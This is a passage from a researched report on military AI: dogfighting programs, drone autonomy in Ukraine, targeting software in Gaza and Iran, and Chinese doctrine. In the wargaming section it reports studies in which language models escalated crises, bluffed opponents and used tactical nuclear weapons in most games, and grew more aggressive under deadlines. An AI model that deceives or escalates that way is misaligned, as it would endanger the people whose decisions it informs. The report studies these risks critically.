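Aerial combat is a harder test of reaction speed, because a pilot who reacts late can lose in seconds. DARPA held the best-known contest in August 2020. Eight teams trained programs to fly a simulated F-16 fighter, and the winner, built by Heron Systems, then won 5–0 against a human F-16 pilot with more than 2,000 flying hours. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) reports that Lockheed Martin's second-place program also beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school 5–0.

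The Lockheed program used reinforcement learning. It tried manoeuvres, received a score and kept what worked. Because the simulation ran faster than real time, the program could practise in tens of thousands of fights, more than any human pilot could. This is an advantage wherever a good simulator exists.

"Perfect information" gave the programs another advantage. Fifty times in each simulated second, a program could read its opponent's exact position, speed, direction and remaining health, without sensor errors. A real pilot might lose sight of an opponent in the sun or behind part of the cockpit, and radar can produce false readings. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' account, explains that the pilot's virtual-reality headset was supposed to show him the same information. He still had to look at the display and interpret it, while the program received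 numbers it could use at once. DeMay and colleagues list perfect information among the contest's unrealistic features.

Shooting was unrealistic too. A program inflicted damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its own aircraft, between 500 and 3,000 feet away, without having to fire a gun and hit the target. Damage accumulated twice as fast at 500 feet as at 1,750. A program that can hold a precise angle does very well under this rule. Heron's program won mostly with quick head-on attacks.

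The human pilot was also used to peacetime safety rules. Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that these rules forbid passing within 500 feet of another aircraft and restrict the angle of a gun attack. The program had no such limits and exploited his habits. He lasted longer in each round as he adapted, but he never hit the program's aircraft.

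DARPA then moved such programs into the X-62A, an F-16 modified for this kind of test. The programs first flew it in December 2022, and DARPA (2023) reported some differences from the simulation. Defense News (2024) reported that the programs that won in simulation had not yet learned to follow safety guidelines. Engineers had to train them to do so, and by September 2023 had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

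That September, an X-62A under AI control fought a crewed F-16 over California. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that in nose-to-nose passes the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a speed that covers that distance in little more than a second. Two safety pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take over, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. This is good evidence that a program can fly a real fighter close to another one without breaking the rules.

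The X-62A dogfights are much weaker evidence about who would win. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reported that officials withheld the results for what they called national security reasons. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, flew in the X-62A during a mock fight in May 2024 and told The Cipher Brief that it was "roughly an even fight" against a very experienced pilot. He thought the AI would have beaten a less experienced one. Kendall was promoting a plan to buy more than 1,000 uncrewed combat aircraft, so he had a reason to rate the AI highly. Yet even he described a much closer contest than the AI's 5–0 win in simulation, which suggests that the simulation overstated the machine's advantage.

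Many of the X-62A's early tests still used simulated sensor data. In April 2026 the Air Force and Lockheed Martin replaced this with live data from an infrared sensor. The AI flew 27 intercepts of a real T-38 training jet over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the intercepts successful. These tests reduce the concern about perfect information, because an infrared sensor gives an incomplete and sometimes mistaken picture. However, steering towards a training jet is easier than beating a fighter that releases flares and shoots back. Army Recognition reports separate tests of software that evades missiles.

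The Air Force is now fitting ordinary F-16s with equipment that lets a pilot hand control to AI with a switch. DARPA (2026) announced the first flights in July and plans to use these aircraft to study fights between several aircraft beyond visual range, which are more typical of modern air war than dogfights. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the programme, said that "many hard questions remain" about whether combat AI can be trusted in the confusion of war. His caution carries some weight because he led the test pilot school during the 2023 dogfights and had reason to praise them.

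### Language models in a crisis

DASH tools and dogfighting programs work towards goals that people set. Language models can also weigh goals against each other, so researchers have had them play governments to test how they handle a crisis.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each game, eight copies of one model each ran an imaginary country for 14 turns. They could choose among 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack, and the game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. All five models tended to escalate, and several built up arms even when the game began peacefully. On a scale that gave a violent attack 28 points and a nuclear one 60, GPT-3.5's average score rose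 from about 10 to 26 in games that began peacefully. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from the version of GPT-4 without safety training.

Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, also from 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts and several OpenAI models the same crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The models and experts agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and they responded differently to changes in the scenario. Using a model as a stand-in for human opponents is therefore risky for a headquarters, even if most of the model's answers look sensible.

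In 2025, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at CSIS tested seven models on 400 expert-written foreign-policy scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often gave more cautious advice to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain, so an American commander and a Chinese one could get different advice from the same model in the same position.

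Kenneth Payne argued in 2016 that AI would leave strategy to humans. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in early 2026, he had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models bluffed, tried to read each other's intentions and remembered broken promises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever surrendered or met its opponent's demands. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it had a deadline.

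These newer models were clearly better strategists than those of 2024, but they were not more peaceful. The 95 per cent figure does not estimate what would happen in a real crisis. Payne's games were about nuclear confrontation and gave the models a ladder of nuclear options, with nobody's life at stake. He did not test human players under the same rules, and people also take risks in games that they would avoid in office. The effect of deadlines is more worrying, because it came from a change within the same game. If commanders use AI to speed up their decisions, they will often give it short deadlines.

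### Whether human approval is a real check

General Claude calls for a person to check each plan, but that protects against bad plans only if the person notices them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published in 2024. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system.

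The results depended on how much people knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust the machine, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course could therefore make an officer worse at checking the software, by replacing distrust with too much trust. The participants were ordinary adults, and trained soldiers might do better at a task they knew well.

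Colin Holbrook and colleagues simulated a higher-stakes decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, also from 2024. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then decided from memory whether to fire a missile at one of them. After they made a first choice, a robot gave a randomly generated opinion. When it disagreed, people changed their minds roughly three-fifths to two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. Asking officers to decide for themselves first may therefore not be enough to prevent overtrust.

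Faulty AI advice can also mislead experts. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each had 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Some received advice from a language model that contained deliberate errors in half the cases, and their diagnostic scores averaged 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. Medicine differs from war, but a doctor with time to read a case is better placed to catch errors than a battle manager with 300 options for a single target.

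Some people trust AI too little. The War Zone reports that a pilot in earlier DARPA tests switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. In DASH 3, a lieutenant who had been sceptical said some of the software's answers were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point, which is a reasonable view if she knew which parts to fix. The trial's organisers reported that operators' trust grew as they used the software, but not whether operators got better at telling good plans from bad ones.

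More accurate software may make checking harder. If 97 per cent of plans are viable, a planner sees a bad one about once in 33, and people tend to pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right. A headquarters could measure this by occasionally adding a known bad plan to the real proposals and counting how many planners catch it, much as airports test their baggage screeners.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, prefers to keep the tasks given to AI narrow. Officers can then still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like, he told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. This is sensible, but it gives up some of the benefit of software that can plan across air, sea, space and cyberspace at once, a task for which few officers have any intuition.

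### From a controlled test to a war

Controlled tests can show what software can do under known conditions. DASH and the X-62A flights provide strong evidence that machines can draft a usable plan in seconds and fly a fighter at close quarters. Analysts can often learn more about war from failures in such tests than from successes. Software that overlooks clouds in a quiet office will probably overlook them under fire, but a tool that scores 97 per cent on clean data may do much worse when an enemy is corrupting the data.

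The trials provide little evidence that a force must remove people from its decisions to keep up. Suppose software drafts a plan in one minute and an officer spends five minutes checking it. The plan is ready in six minutes instead of 19, so the force keeps most of the time saved. An enemy that skips the check would be five minutes ahead, which matters only against a tight deadline.

DASH measured only how quickly and how well one side planned. To test the stronger claim, the Air Force would need two sides with equally good software, only one of which required human approval. Each side would have to be free to jam and deceive the other. The organisers would count both the battles each side won and the wrongful attacks it made, because a side that wins faster but shoots at its own aircraft may not have gained much.

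Even that experiment would miss a lot. Crews in a simulator don't run out of fuel because a convoy failed to arrive, and crews who fear for their lives may treat a machine's advice differently than volunteers in Las Vegas do. Tests also last days, whereas an enemy in a war has months to learn how the software behaves. A tactic that works against a planning tool once could work against every copy of it until someone noticed and sent out a correction. Combat records can show some of these effects, but it is much harder to isolate them there than in an experiment.

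## Evidence from wars on how much autonomy is in use

Most of what analysts know about autonomy in combat comes from Ukraine, where both sides build millions of drones and have spent almost five years learning to counter them. Software there now steers drones and recognises and follows vehicles, but in almost every documented case a person still picks the target. In Gaza and Iran, militaries have mainly used AI away from the front, to propose targets to officers.

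### Why jamming pushes both sides towards autonomy

Much of the fighting in Ukraine involves first-person-view (FPV) drones, small explosive craft that pilots steer by watching video from an onboard camera. The video and the pilot's commands usually travel by radio, so an enemy who broadcasts noise on the same frequencies can cut off the pilot's view or send the drone off course. Hills and trees can also block the signal as the drone descends, just when the pilot needs to aim.

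Jamming affects other weapons too, such as Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. Its accuracy fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive, according to *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French research institute Ifri (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026).

Armies can get around jamming with drones that finish the attack by themselves, or with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable to carry the signals. Nobody can jam the cable, and the pilot keeps control to the end, but the cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to fly. Russian cable drones usually reach 10 to 25 kilometres, though some reports put the longest flights at 65. Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to stop depending on radio, but they can do that without autonomy.

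FPV pilots hand over control to the drone because the radio link may break. This kind of autonomy therefore has little to do with the theory that combat will become too fast for human decision-making. A radio that nobody could jam would remove much of the pressure to automate these drones.

Some of it would remain, because Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Interviewees repeatedly described the aim of replacing soldiers in direct combat with machines.

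### Navigation and the last stretch to the target

Long-range drones must navigate where Russia blocks or falsifies GPS signals. Ukraine's defence ministry described its method in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). An onboard camera scans roads, rivers and the shape of the land, and software finds the drone's position by matching them to stored satellite pictures. Snow changes how the ground looks, which can cause errors in a poorly trained system. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate this way, said the matching was only "one piece of 35 other things" that had to work.

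To automate the final approach to a target, engineers add a small computer and camera to the drone's normal controls. The pilot flies close, marks the target and lets the software steer. Simple versions follow a patch that contrasts with its background, which requires no machine learning. Better ones are trained to distinguish types of vehicle, so they can keep tracking one in a cluttered scene. The software usually takes over for the final several hundred metres, according to *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026). It can sometimes take over sooner, since CSIS found that drones could recognise targets from about one kilometre away in combat and two in ideal conditions.

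Estimates of how much this improves the hit rate vary. CSIS reports a rise from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. War Room's *Artificial Intelligence’s Growing Role in Modern Warfare*, an article in the US Army War College's online journal, gives a rise from 30–50 per cent to about 80 per cent. In 2024, an unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters the same 30–50 per cent range for manual drones, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*.

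The two accounts give similar hit rates for guided drones but not for manual ones, so they imply very different benefits from guidance. If guidance raises the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent, an army needs on average 1.3 drones for each hit instead of 6.7, a reduction of 80 per cent. If it raises the rate from 40 to 80 per cent, the reduction is only 50 per cent. Both manual hit rates could be right in different places, because jamming varies along the front and pilots vary in skill.

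Nobody has published a trial in which comparable crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. Officials and manufacturers supplied many of these figures, and both gain if foreign governments think the technology works. CSIS also notes that precision is not very high and that Ukrainian forces may accept a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may be enough to stop a van but not a tank.

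The spread of guided drones is better evidence that they work. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By July 2026, guidance was widespread on FPVs and on larger "middle-strike" drones that attack supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front, according to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026). Large numbers of badly trained kits had reached the front in 2024 and quickly failed, but units that had tried the software kept using it.

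Lyuba Shipovich, who runs the Ukrainian group Dignitas, told War Room that guidance could cost as little as $25 per drone. On a $500 drone, that would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate from 40 per cent to just over 42. Guidance also shortens training, since soldiers can learn the automatic functions in half an hour to a day.

### Recognition, coordination and choice

Software is less reliable when it has to find a target for itself. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can reportedly identify 64 types of military target. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press for *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that his model recognised Russian vehicles with more than 80 per cent certainty. But that figure is the model's own confidence score, which can be high even when the identification is wrong.

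An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces gave the same outlet a much less favorable account, saying that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see. But CSIS reports that AI can detect decoys and camouflage that fool people. Both could be true of different targets, though the officer has no product to sell. Targets that cover only a few pixels are especially hard to detect, and better cameras cost more than many armies want to spend on a single-use drone.

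An enemy can also change what the camera sees. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia and attacked bombers at their airfields. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group, said the Russians then repainted their aircraft and put tyres on them so they would no longer match the pictures stored in a drone. Ukraine's engineers can add the disguised aircraft to the training data only after somebody notices the disguise.

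Coordinating several drones is still mostly experimental. The Ukrainian company Swarmer sells software that divides a task among drones. It trained the software on data from more than 82,000 combat missions. Kostiuk and colleagues found that units using it typically fly three to eight drones at once. Larger groups strain the radio network, cost more and are exposed to jamming.

In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. The attack succeeded, but soldiers still made the decisions, operating the machines by remote control from out of danger.

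People still choose the targets in most cases. More than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts told Euromaidan Press that no weapon yet reliably navigates, searches, selects and strikes without a pilot. One of them, a drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard, said both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in September that AI still could not fully replace the operator (*Without GPS and Constant Communication*, 2026).

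People disagree about whether autonomous weapons are in use partly because they define the term differently. General Philip Breedlove, a former NATO commander, told The Cipher Brief in 2024 that no weapon was truly autonomous. He said people send weapons into an area they have chosen, where the weapons "kill targets that they autonomously recognize as the target". Such weapons are autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because nobody picks the individual target after launch. UN experts suggested that a Turkish-made drone may have hunted fighters in this way in Libya in 2020. Occasional use is therefore quite likely, but there is no good public evidence that any army relies on such weapons.

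Human operators may also be deciding less. In October 2026, Radio Svoboda's Kuzakov and Martyshchenko quoted a user who praised AI for detecting a target a kilometre away and marking it with a square when the operator might not see it at all. An operator who approves that target is formally in the loop but depends on the software for the judgement. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

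### How quickly each side answers the other

Each new method in Ukraine has soon met a countermeasure, often a simple one.

| Period | New method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Ukraine spots Russian columns with commercial quadcopters | Russia jams them from trucks |
| 2023 | Explosive FPV drones strike directly | Soldiers and vehicles carry jammers weighing 1 to 30 kilograms |
| 2024 | Cables make drones immune to jamming | Troops turn to nets, guns and interceptor drones |
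| 2025–26 | Software steers the drone after the link fails | Crews disguise likely targets |

Engineers can copy captured hardware within weeks, according to CSIS. Software is harder to copy because Ukrainian companies encrypt it, so an engineer who opens a captured drone can find the camera and the chip but not a usable version of the model.

Developing a technology first has not guaranteed a lasting advantage. Ukraine began experimenting with cable drones in 2022 but struggled to make them in large numbers. Russia saw the technology, increased production from November 2024 and soon used it on a large scale. Ukraine therefore lost much of the benefit of its roughly two-year head start to a rival with better factories.

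Ukraine and Russia were closer in developing drones with machine vision. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* dates Ukraine's demonstration of such drones to March 2024. Russian developers presented the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target, in June 2024 and announced serial production in May 2025. An operator chooses the Tyuvik's target, and the drone then attacks by itself. Ukraine was also working on an answer to Russia's Lancet, an older attack drone with machine vision, so neither side simply copied the other.

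### Russia as a rival

Russia's main strength is production. It has more resources than Ukraine and a more centralised system, so it can mass-produce a design once it works. It also has powerful jammers, and its Rubicon drone centre prioritises hunting Ukrainian operators. The threat to operators gives Ukraine another reason to automate, since pilots who don't have to steer a drone all the way to its target can work from farther away.

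Russian software seems to be improving from a low starting point. In 2024 the analyst Zak Kallenborn told The Cipher Brief that Lancet's autonomy was generally not very good. By 2026 Hipp thought the AI in loitering munitions made by ZALA, Lancet's manufacturer, was "getting better and better". His company works with Ukraine and benefits from alarm about Russia, but it has collected data from the munitions and he has studied them. Russia has become more secretive about its military AI since 2022, so outsiders could easily underestimate it.

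Russia's clearest weakness is organisation. Stepanenko says Russia is still developing an equivalent of Delta, the Ukrainian system that combines reports and video from many units. Russia and Ukraine both rely on Chinese chips, motors, magnets and batteries, so China has some influence over how fast they can build.

Russia has shown less concern than most governments about human control of autonomous weapons. Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* reports that Russia told the UN in 2023 it wasn't overly worried about keeping total, direct control of them. If scruples were the main obstacle to autonomy, Russia should be well ahead of Ukraine by now, but there is no public sign that it is. Reliability, computing power and good training data are more likely obstacles, and an army can't remove those by relaxing its rules. The Russian case is therefore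 evidence against the idea that a less scrupulous rival will automatically pull ahead.

### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case of AI speeding up the choice of human targets. The Israeli military's Lavender system reportedly marked up to 37,000 people as potential militants. Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine in April 2024, reported that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man, even though an internal check had found that about one in ten names was wrong. The Israeli military disputed this account, saying the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

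If Abraham's figures are right, the software wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Twenty officers working ten hours a day could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished in a month, and Abraham published six months into the war. People could have done this task fast enough, so commanders who accepted a 20-second check were choosing to save staff time rather than responding to an enemy who acted at machine speed.

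By late September 2024, more than 42,000 people had died in Gaza, according to local health authorities. No public data separates deaths caused by misidentification from those that commanders foresaw and accepted when they approved a strike, so analysts can't use the total to judge how accurate the software was.

American operations against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, were faster and larger. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of the 2017 drone-video project, combined intelligence and helped staff choose targets and weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites a Washington Post report that Maven, with the chatbot Claude inside it, had suggested hundreds of targets, given their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One (2026) cautions that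 Claude is only one part of Maven.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But in Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, described the attack as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If American forces managed about half as much 23 years earlier, Maven probably didn't multiply the number of possible strikes by ten, though it may have multiplied the number of targets that a staff of a given size could prepare.

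The pace then fell, settling at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The software presumably worked as fast in the third week as on the first day, so something else must have limited the pace, such as the supply of aircraft, munitions or worthwhile targets. The Pentagon and Palantir, which builds Maven, declined to comment on how well the system performed.

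The worst known error came on the first day, when a Tomahawk missile hit a primary school in Minab. More than 170 people died, mostly pupils, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data may have caused the strike.

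The Minab school building had once belonged to a military base. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and afterwards had public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly used that label to prepare the coordinates without checking recent images. Three sources later told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

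No public evidence shows that AI chose the school. The Washington Post (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. People approved the strike, but their approval could not correct a mistake in the data they relied on. There was time to check the target, since it was a fixed building that had been a school for ten years. Software could have helped by comparing old labels with new satellite pictures and flagging the differences.

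One error among 13,000 targets does not give an error rate, because nobody has published a review of the rest. Airwars noted in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* that five months after the strike, the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility or released its findings on the school. The Pentagon has also not published how long officers had to review each target.

### Outcomes, costs and a war over Taiwan

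Drones have changed the war in Ukraine much more than autonomy has. Drones caused less than a tenth of casualties in 2022 and more than 70 per cent by 2025, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. Soldiers now move in twos and threes because larger groups attract attacks. Most of this change happened while people were still flying nearly every drone.

Ukraine, with almost no navy, disabled or destroyed about a third of Russia's pre-war Black Sea fleet using uncrewed boats, aerial drones and missiles. Russia moved important ships from Crimea to the port of Novorossiysk. But Ukrainian crews mostly controlled the boats through Starlink, a commercial satellite network, so the campaign also provides little evidence about what happens when machines make the decisions.

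Autonomy has so far mainly reduced costs, because an army that uses it needs fewer drones for each hit and less training for each pilot. A large enough saving can still change an outcome, and Axe thinks the guided middle-strike drones that began hitting Russian convoys in spring 2026 may prove decisive. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, goes further and calls the war one of the largest revolutions in military affairs in history. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) notes that Schmidt also founded one of the companies supplying AI-enabled drones to Ukraine.

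Advantages in equipment have been brief, but Ukraine has for years kept its lead in combining data from many units. This fits Horowitz's theory that rivals copy organisations more slowly than weapons.

A war over Taiwan would differ from the war in Ukraine in ways that affect each of these functions. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, which is too far for ordinary FPV or cable drones, so these would matter mostly after troops had landed. Middle-strike drones could cross it. They could not navigate by roads and rivers over open water, though they could do so again at the coast. But software may recognise a ship on an empty sea more easily than a tank under trees.

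Kostiuk and colleagues attribute the importance of small drones in Ukraine partly to the weakness of both air forces, and warn that future wars are unlikely to have the same geography or countermeasures. The Black Sea is a closer comparison for a war with China, but Russian defences there have improved enough to make Novorossiysk a difficult target. China could also attack satellite links like those that Ukraine's boats depend on. Jamming would again push both sides towards weapons that can finish an attack without an operator, and there would be fewer civilians at sea for those weapons to hit by mistake.

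The most important difference between the war in Ukraine and a war over Taiwan may be how much time each side has to adapt. Russia and Ukraine have had years to learn from their failures, and Ukraine's guided drones became common only in the fourth year of the full-scale war. If a landing on Taiwan succeeded or failed within a few weeks, both sides would mostly fight with the weapons and software they had on the first day. A year-long blockade would give them time to adapt, provided Taiwan could still get parts.

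## Chinese military writings and purchases as evidence

The PLA has not fought a war for more than four decades, so analysts cannot judge its use of AI from combat records the way they can judge Russia's. They rely on public documents instead. Some read what Chinese officers and scholars publish, and others count what the PLA asks firms to supply.

Articles can show what officers hope for, what worries them and where they disagree. But officers who know about secret programmes cannot write about them, so those who write freely may know little. Writers in official newspapers also have a motive to praise whatever the leadership has just praised, and censors can remove what they dislike. Some articles are aspiration or propaganda, and even an honest one may describe weapons that no PLA unit has.

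Purchases are better evidence of intent than military writings are, because the PLA has set aside money for them, but they are weak evidence of capability. A tender, or request for proposals, only invites firms to bid. The PLA may ask for a system that nobody can build, or accept one that fails in use. Public records also leave out secret purchases.

### What PLA writers mean by intelligentized warfare

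Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization brought engines and armour, and "informatization" linked weapons and sensors through networks. In "intelligentization", AI takes over work that people did with those networks, such as interpreting images, comparing plans and steering weapons. China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the PLA in October 2017 to speed up intelligentization.

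In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), two analysts at CNA, an American research organisation, surveyed 52 Chinese articles on intelligentized warfare published over the next three years. The articles came from outlets linked to the Communist Party, the government or the PLA, and 69 per cent were from the army's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*. Few authors defined the term, and there was no consensus on its meaning. They agreed more about what this kind of warfare would require, with 31 of the articles discussing data, algorithms or computing power.

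Chinese military writers expected uncrewed weapons to do most of the fighting. Some weapons would hide near a target and wait for the order to attack, while swarms of cheap ones would use up a defender's expensive missiles. Many writers also wanted to distort the enemy's understanding of the battle by feeding false data to its software or spreading disinformation among its soldiers and citizens.

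Some of the Chinese military writers in this sample thought AI would cut decision times from seconds to milliseconds, but most still wanted people in command. They typically kept strategy for humans and gave machines more freedom in tactics. They argued that machines lack creativity and that wars are about influencing people, and some cited the Maoist teaching that people decide wars. Only a minority expected a "battlefield singularity," in which machines replace human commanders because the brain can no longer keep up, though American writers on the PLA have made the idea well known.

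Those in the majority may have been less sincere than they appear, because an officer writing in the *PLA Daily* can hardly argue that machines will make the party's soldiers unnecessary. The survey is also dated, since it ended two years before ChatGPT appeared.

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), published in a journal of the US National Defense University, Japanese colonel Koichiro Takagi examined about 370 articles on military theory that the *PLA Daily* published in 2023. Of these, 132 discussed military AI. The most common use was decision-making (40 articles), followed by uncrewed weapons (27), operations to influence people's thinking (14) and battlefield awareness (10).

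Some Chinese military writers expected AI to enter command in three phases. It would first help commanders with questions such as which past battles resembled the present one, then draft whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions from planning through combat. Others thought current AI could only assist and that people would stay in charge for the foreseeable future.

Takagi concludes that the PLA knows the limits of AI but is betting on it anyway. In the articles, Chinese writers warned of runaway weapons, biased training data, enemy deception and crises that move too fast for politicians. They hoped that new forms of war would make many old problems irrelevant, much as the car ended London's problem with horse manure. They also liked the saying that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them.

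The comparison with horses is not very convincing. Cars got rid of the manure problem, but software that depends on data is still vulnerable to false data, probably more so than the staff officers it replaces. Takagi gives historical examples on both sides. In the 1920s Giulio Douhet and other theorists wrongly predicted that bombers could win wars alone. But Germany worked out how to use tanks while the technology was still immature, and in 1940 it defeated a French army that had more and better tanks.

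### Chinese experts' doubts about data, networks and testing

Technical journals contain more specific complaints than newspapers do. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12.

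Data was a major worry for Chinese military writers. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the PLA still kept some records on paper, which introduced errors and stopped other units from training software on them. Others said that the services struggled to share data. China has no recent combat data, and exercises are less intense than war, so a weapon trained on exercise data may behave differently in battle. Even data from a war would not fully solve the problem, because enemy decoys would make it hard to label correctly afterwards.

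Some authors proposed getting around the shortage with simulated data or methods that learn from few examples, and others proposed bringing in commercial firms that specialise in processing data. These proposals suggest that these authors did not think China's size had already given the PLA the military data it needed.

The experts also doubted their networks. Drones produce more video than many military links can carry, jamming can cut the links, and radio works very badly under water. Some experts therefore wanted more autonomous weapons, as Ukrainian engineers do for the same reason.

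Chinese military writers complained that testing lacked standards and was expensive, and pointed out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet. A drone that works alone must also be tested as part of a swarm. Many of the writers did not trust the software. They feared that it would attack civilians or friendly troops, or start a war by mistake, and that its users would be unable to work out why. Their reasons for caution were practical as well as moral, since soldiers may refuse to use a weapon they don't trust.

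Bresnick's study is good evidence that these problems existed, but it can't show how widespread the doubts were. He selected the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, which the other 71 did not. He also read recommendations as signs of weakness, because openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career. That is reasonable, but some authors may simply have wanted money. For example, the vice chairman of a sensor-industry alliance gave one of the harshest accounts of Chinese sensors, then went on to ask for government funding.

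Most of the authors Bresnick surveyed worried that AI could undermine stability between major powers. Pollpeter and Kerrigan, however, found authors who welcomed the chance to strike first, and none who discussed how a first strike might escalate. The choice of articles probably explains this difference. Bresnick searched for articles that combined AI with terms such as "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", so he was much more likely to find people who study escalation.

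### What the PLA asked firms to supply

Counting purchases avoids some of these problems. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) applied this method to nearly 350 AI-related equipment contracts from 2020. A later CSET paper, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), drew on more than 9,000 requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

The researchers used keywords and an OpenAI language model to find the requests, and the model also translated them. They then read a large subset themselves and checked translations against the Chinese. They defined "AI-related" broadly enough to include data collection and hardware that might run AI. Their documents included both early notices of planned PLA purchases and open tenders, so one purchase may have produced more than one document. The total is not a count of AI projects, let alone weapons, and the jump from 350 to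 9,000 does not measure growth.

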